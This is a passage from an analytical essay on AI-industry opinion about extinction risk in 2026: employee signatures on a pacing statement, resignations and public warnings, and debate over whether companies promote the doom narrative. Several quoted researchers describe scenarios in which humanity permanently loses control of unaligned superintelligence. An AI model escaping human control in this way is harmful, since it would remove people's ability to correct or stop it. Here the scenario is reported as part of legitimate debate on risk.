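| Google and Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares don't measure the proportion of staff who are worried. Some staff may not have signed because they never saw the statement, disliked asking the government for help, thought the wording too weak, or feared for their careers. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a launch-day copy of the list, lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Recruiters and sales staff signed as well as scientists.

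Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's. Worried people may prefer to work at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, which must have made signing feel safer for other employees. By contrast, a survey that invites a random sample and promises confidentiality can estimate what share of a group holds a view. The researchers' survey of November 2026 tried to do this for views on slowing AI development.

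Signers also had very different reasons for supporting the same text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down to survive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" shared with superintelligent machines. Gao's and McCoy's views come close to the two narratives of extinction and utopia.

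The statement's vague wording made this possible. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the speaker at Harvard, complained that phrases like "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines that replace humanity. He compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagree about whether it has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, and said nobody would introduce such a bridge by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was soft but thought a blunter one would have attracted fewer signers. The text is therefore the least that all the signers could accept, and many of them hold stronger views.

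### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the replies of two colleagues. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

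Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, calls Hubinger's figure close to the 10% median for loss of control in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The two estimates are further apart than Nolan suggests, because Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within a decade, while the survey question included disempowerment and had no time limit. Survey respondents also did not expect a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence until 2060.

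Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, after which "most people could die". Christiano hopes to prevent superintelligence from being built that way.

Marks's claim about what AI developers believe is the most important for judging expert opinion and the hardest to check. Marks was writing in a personal capacity and cited no survey or count. Insiders can misjudge their colleagues. Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a drastically worse future from too little safety research above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations did. Among published researchers, estimates of the chance of catastrophe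 varied little with seniority. Senior staff at AI companies may differ from senior academics, however, because they see unreleased models.

People who think the risk is tiny also had less reason to give an estimate publicly. A researcher who would have put the risk at 0.5% gains little by contradicting a colleague in front of millions of readers. The published estimates are therefore probably higher than those of a typical employee.

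Similar warnings had been made before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier safety-related departures or joint statements since 2023, and Hinton was already giving odds of 10% to 20% in 2023. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg points out that a claim can spread through repetition whether or not it is true, so its reach is not evidence for it. The September warnings also overlap with the July statement, which both Coxon and Hubinger had signed.

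### Whether the industry promotes the extinction story

Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating their products' power to raise their valuations, and of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The timing seemed to fit, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies' behaviour can also look insincere, as when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in early September against racing ahead, days after OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model.

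A leading AI company can benefit from a limit that also binds the companies behind it. This weakens the usual reply to the charge that warnings from laboratory staff are self-interested, which is that many of the people giving them want limits on their own employers. Signers of the July statement asked for tools that could slow every leading company, including theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

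Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but had just publicly accused the company of acting irresponsibly. The warnings also carried risks that the companies could have avoided with a safer message if they had wanted only to impress investors. Within days, senators from both parties had expressed alarm, and one of them, Bernie Sanders, was proposing a ban on superintelligence.

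The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else by drawing on old tales of intelligent machines and a myth of technological genius. In his account, the technologists are sincere because they have come to believe their own myth. If so, losing shares over it would show only that Coxon believed it too. Ball also objects that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. He rejects the way they frame the question more than any particular probability.

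Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an authority on how societies will respond to it. But the companies can't have created the fear among researchers, even if they now amplify it, because it already appeared in Michie's 1972 poll and in the first AI Impacts survey in 2016, when Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI was less than a year old.
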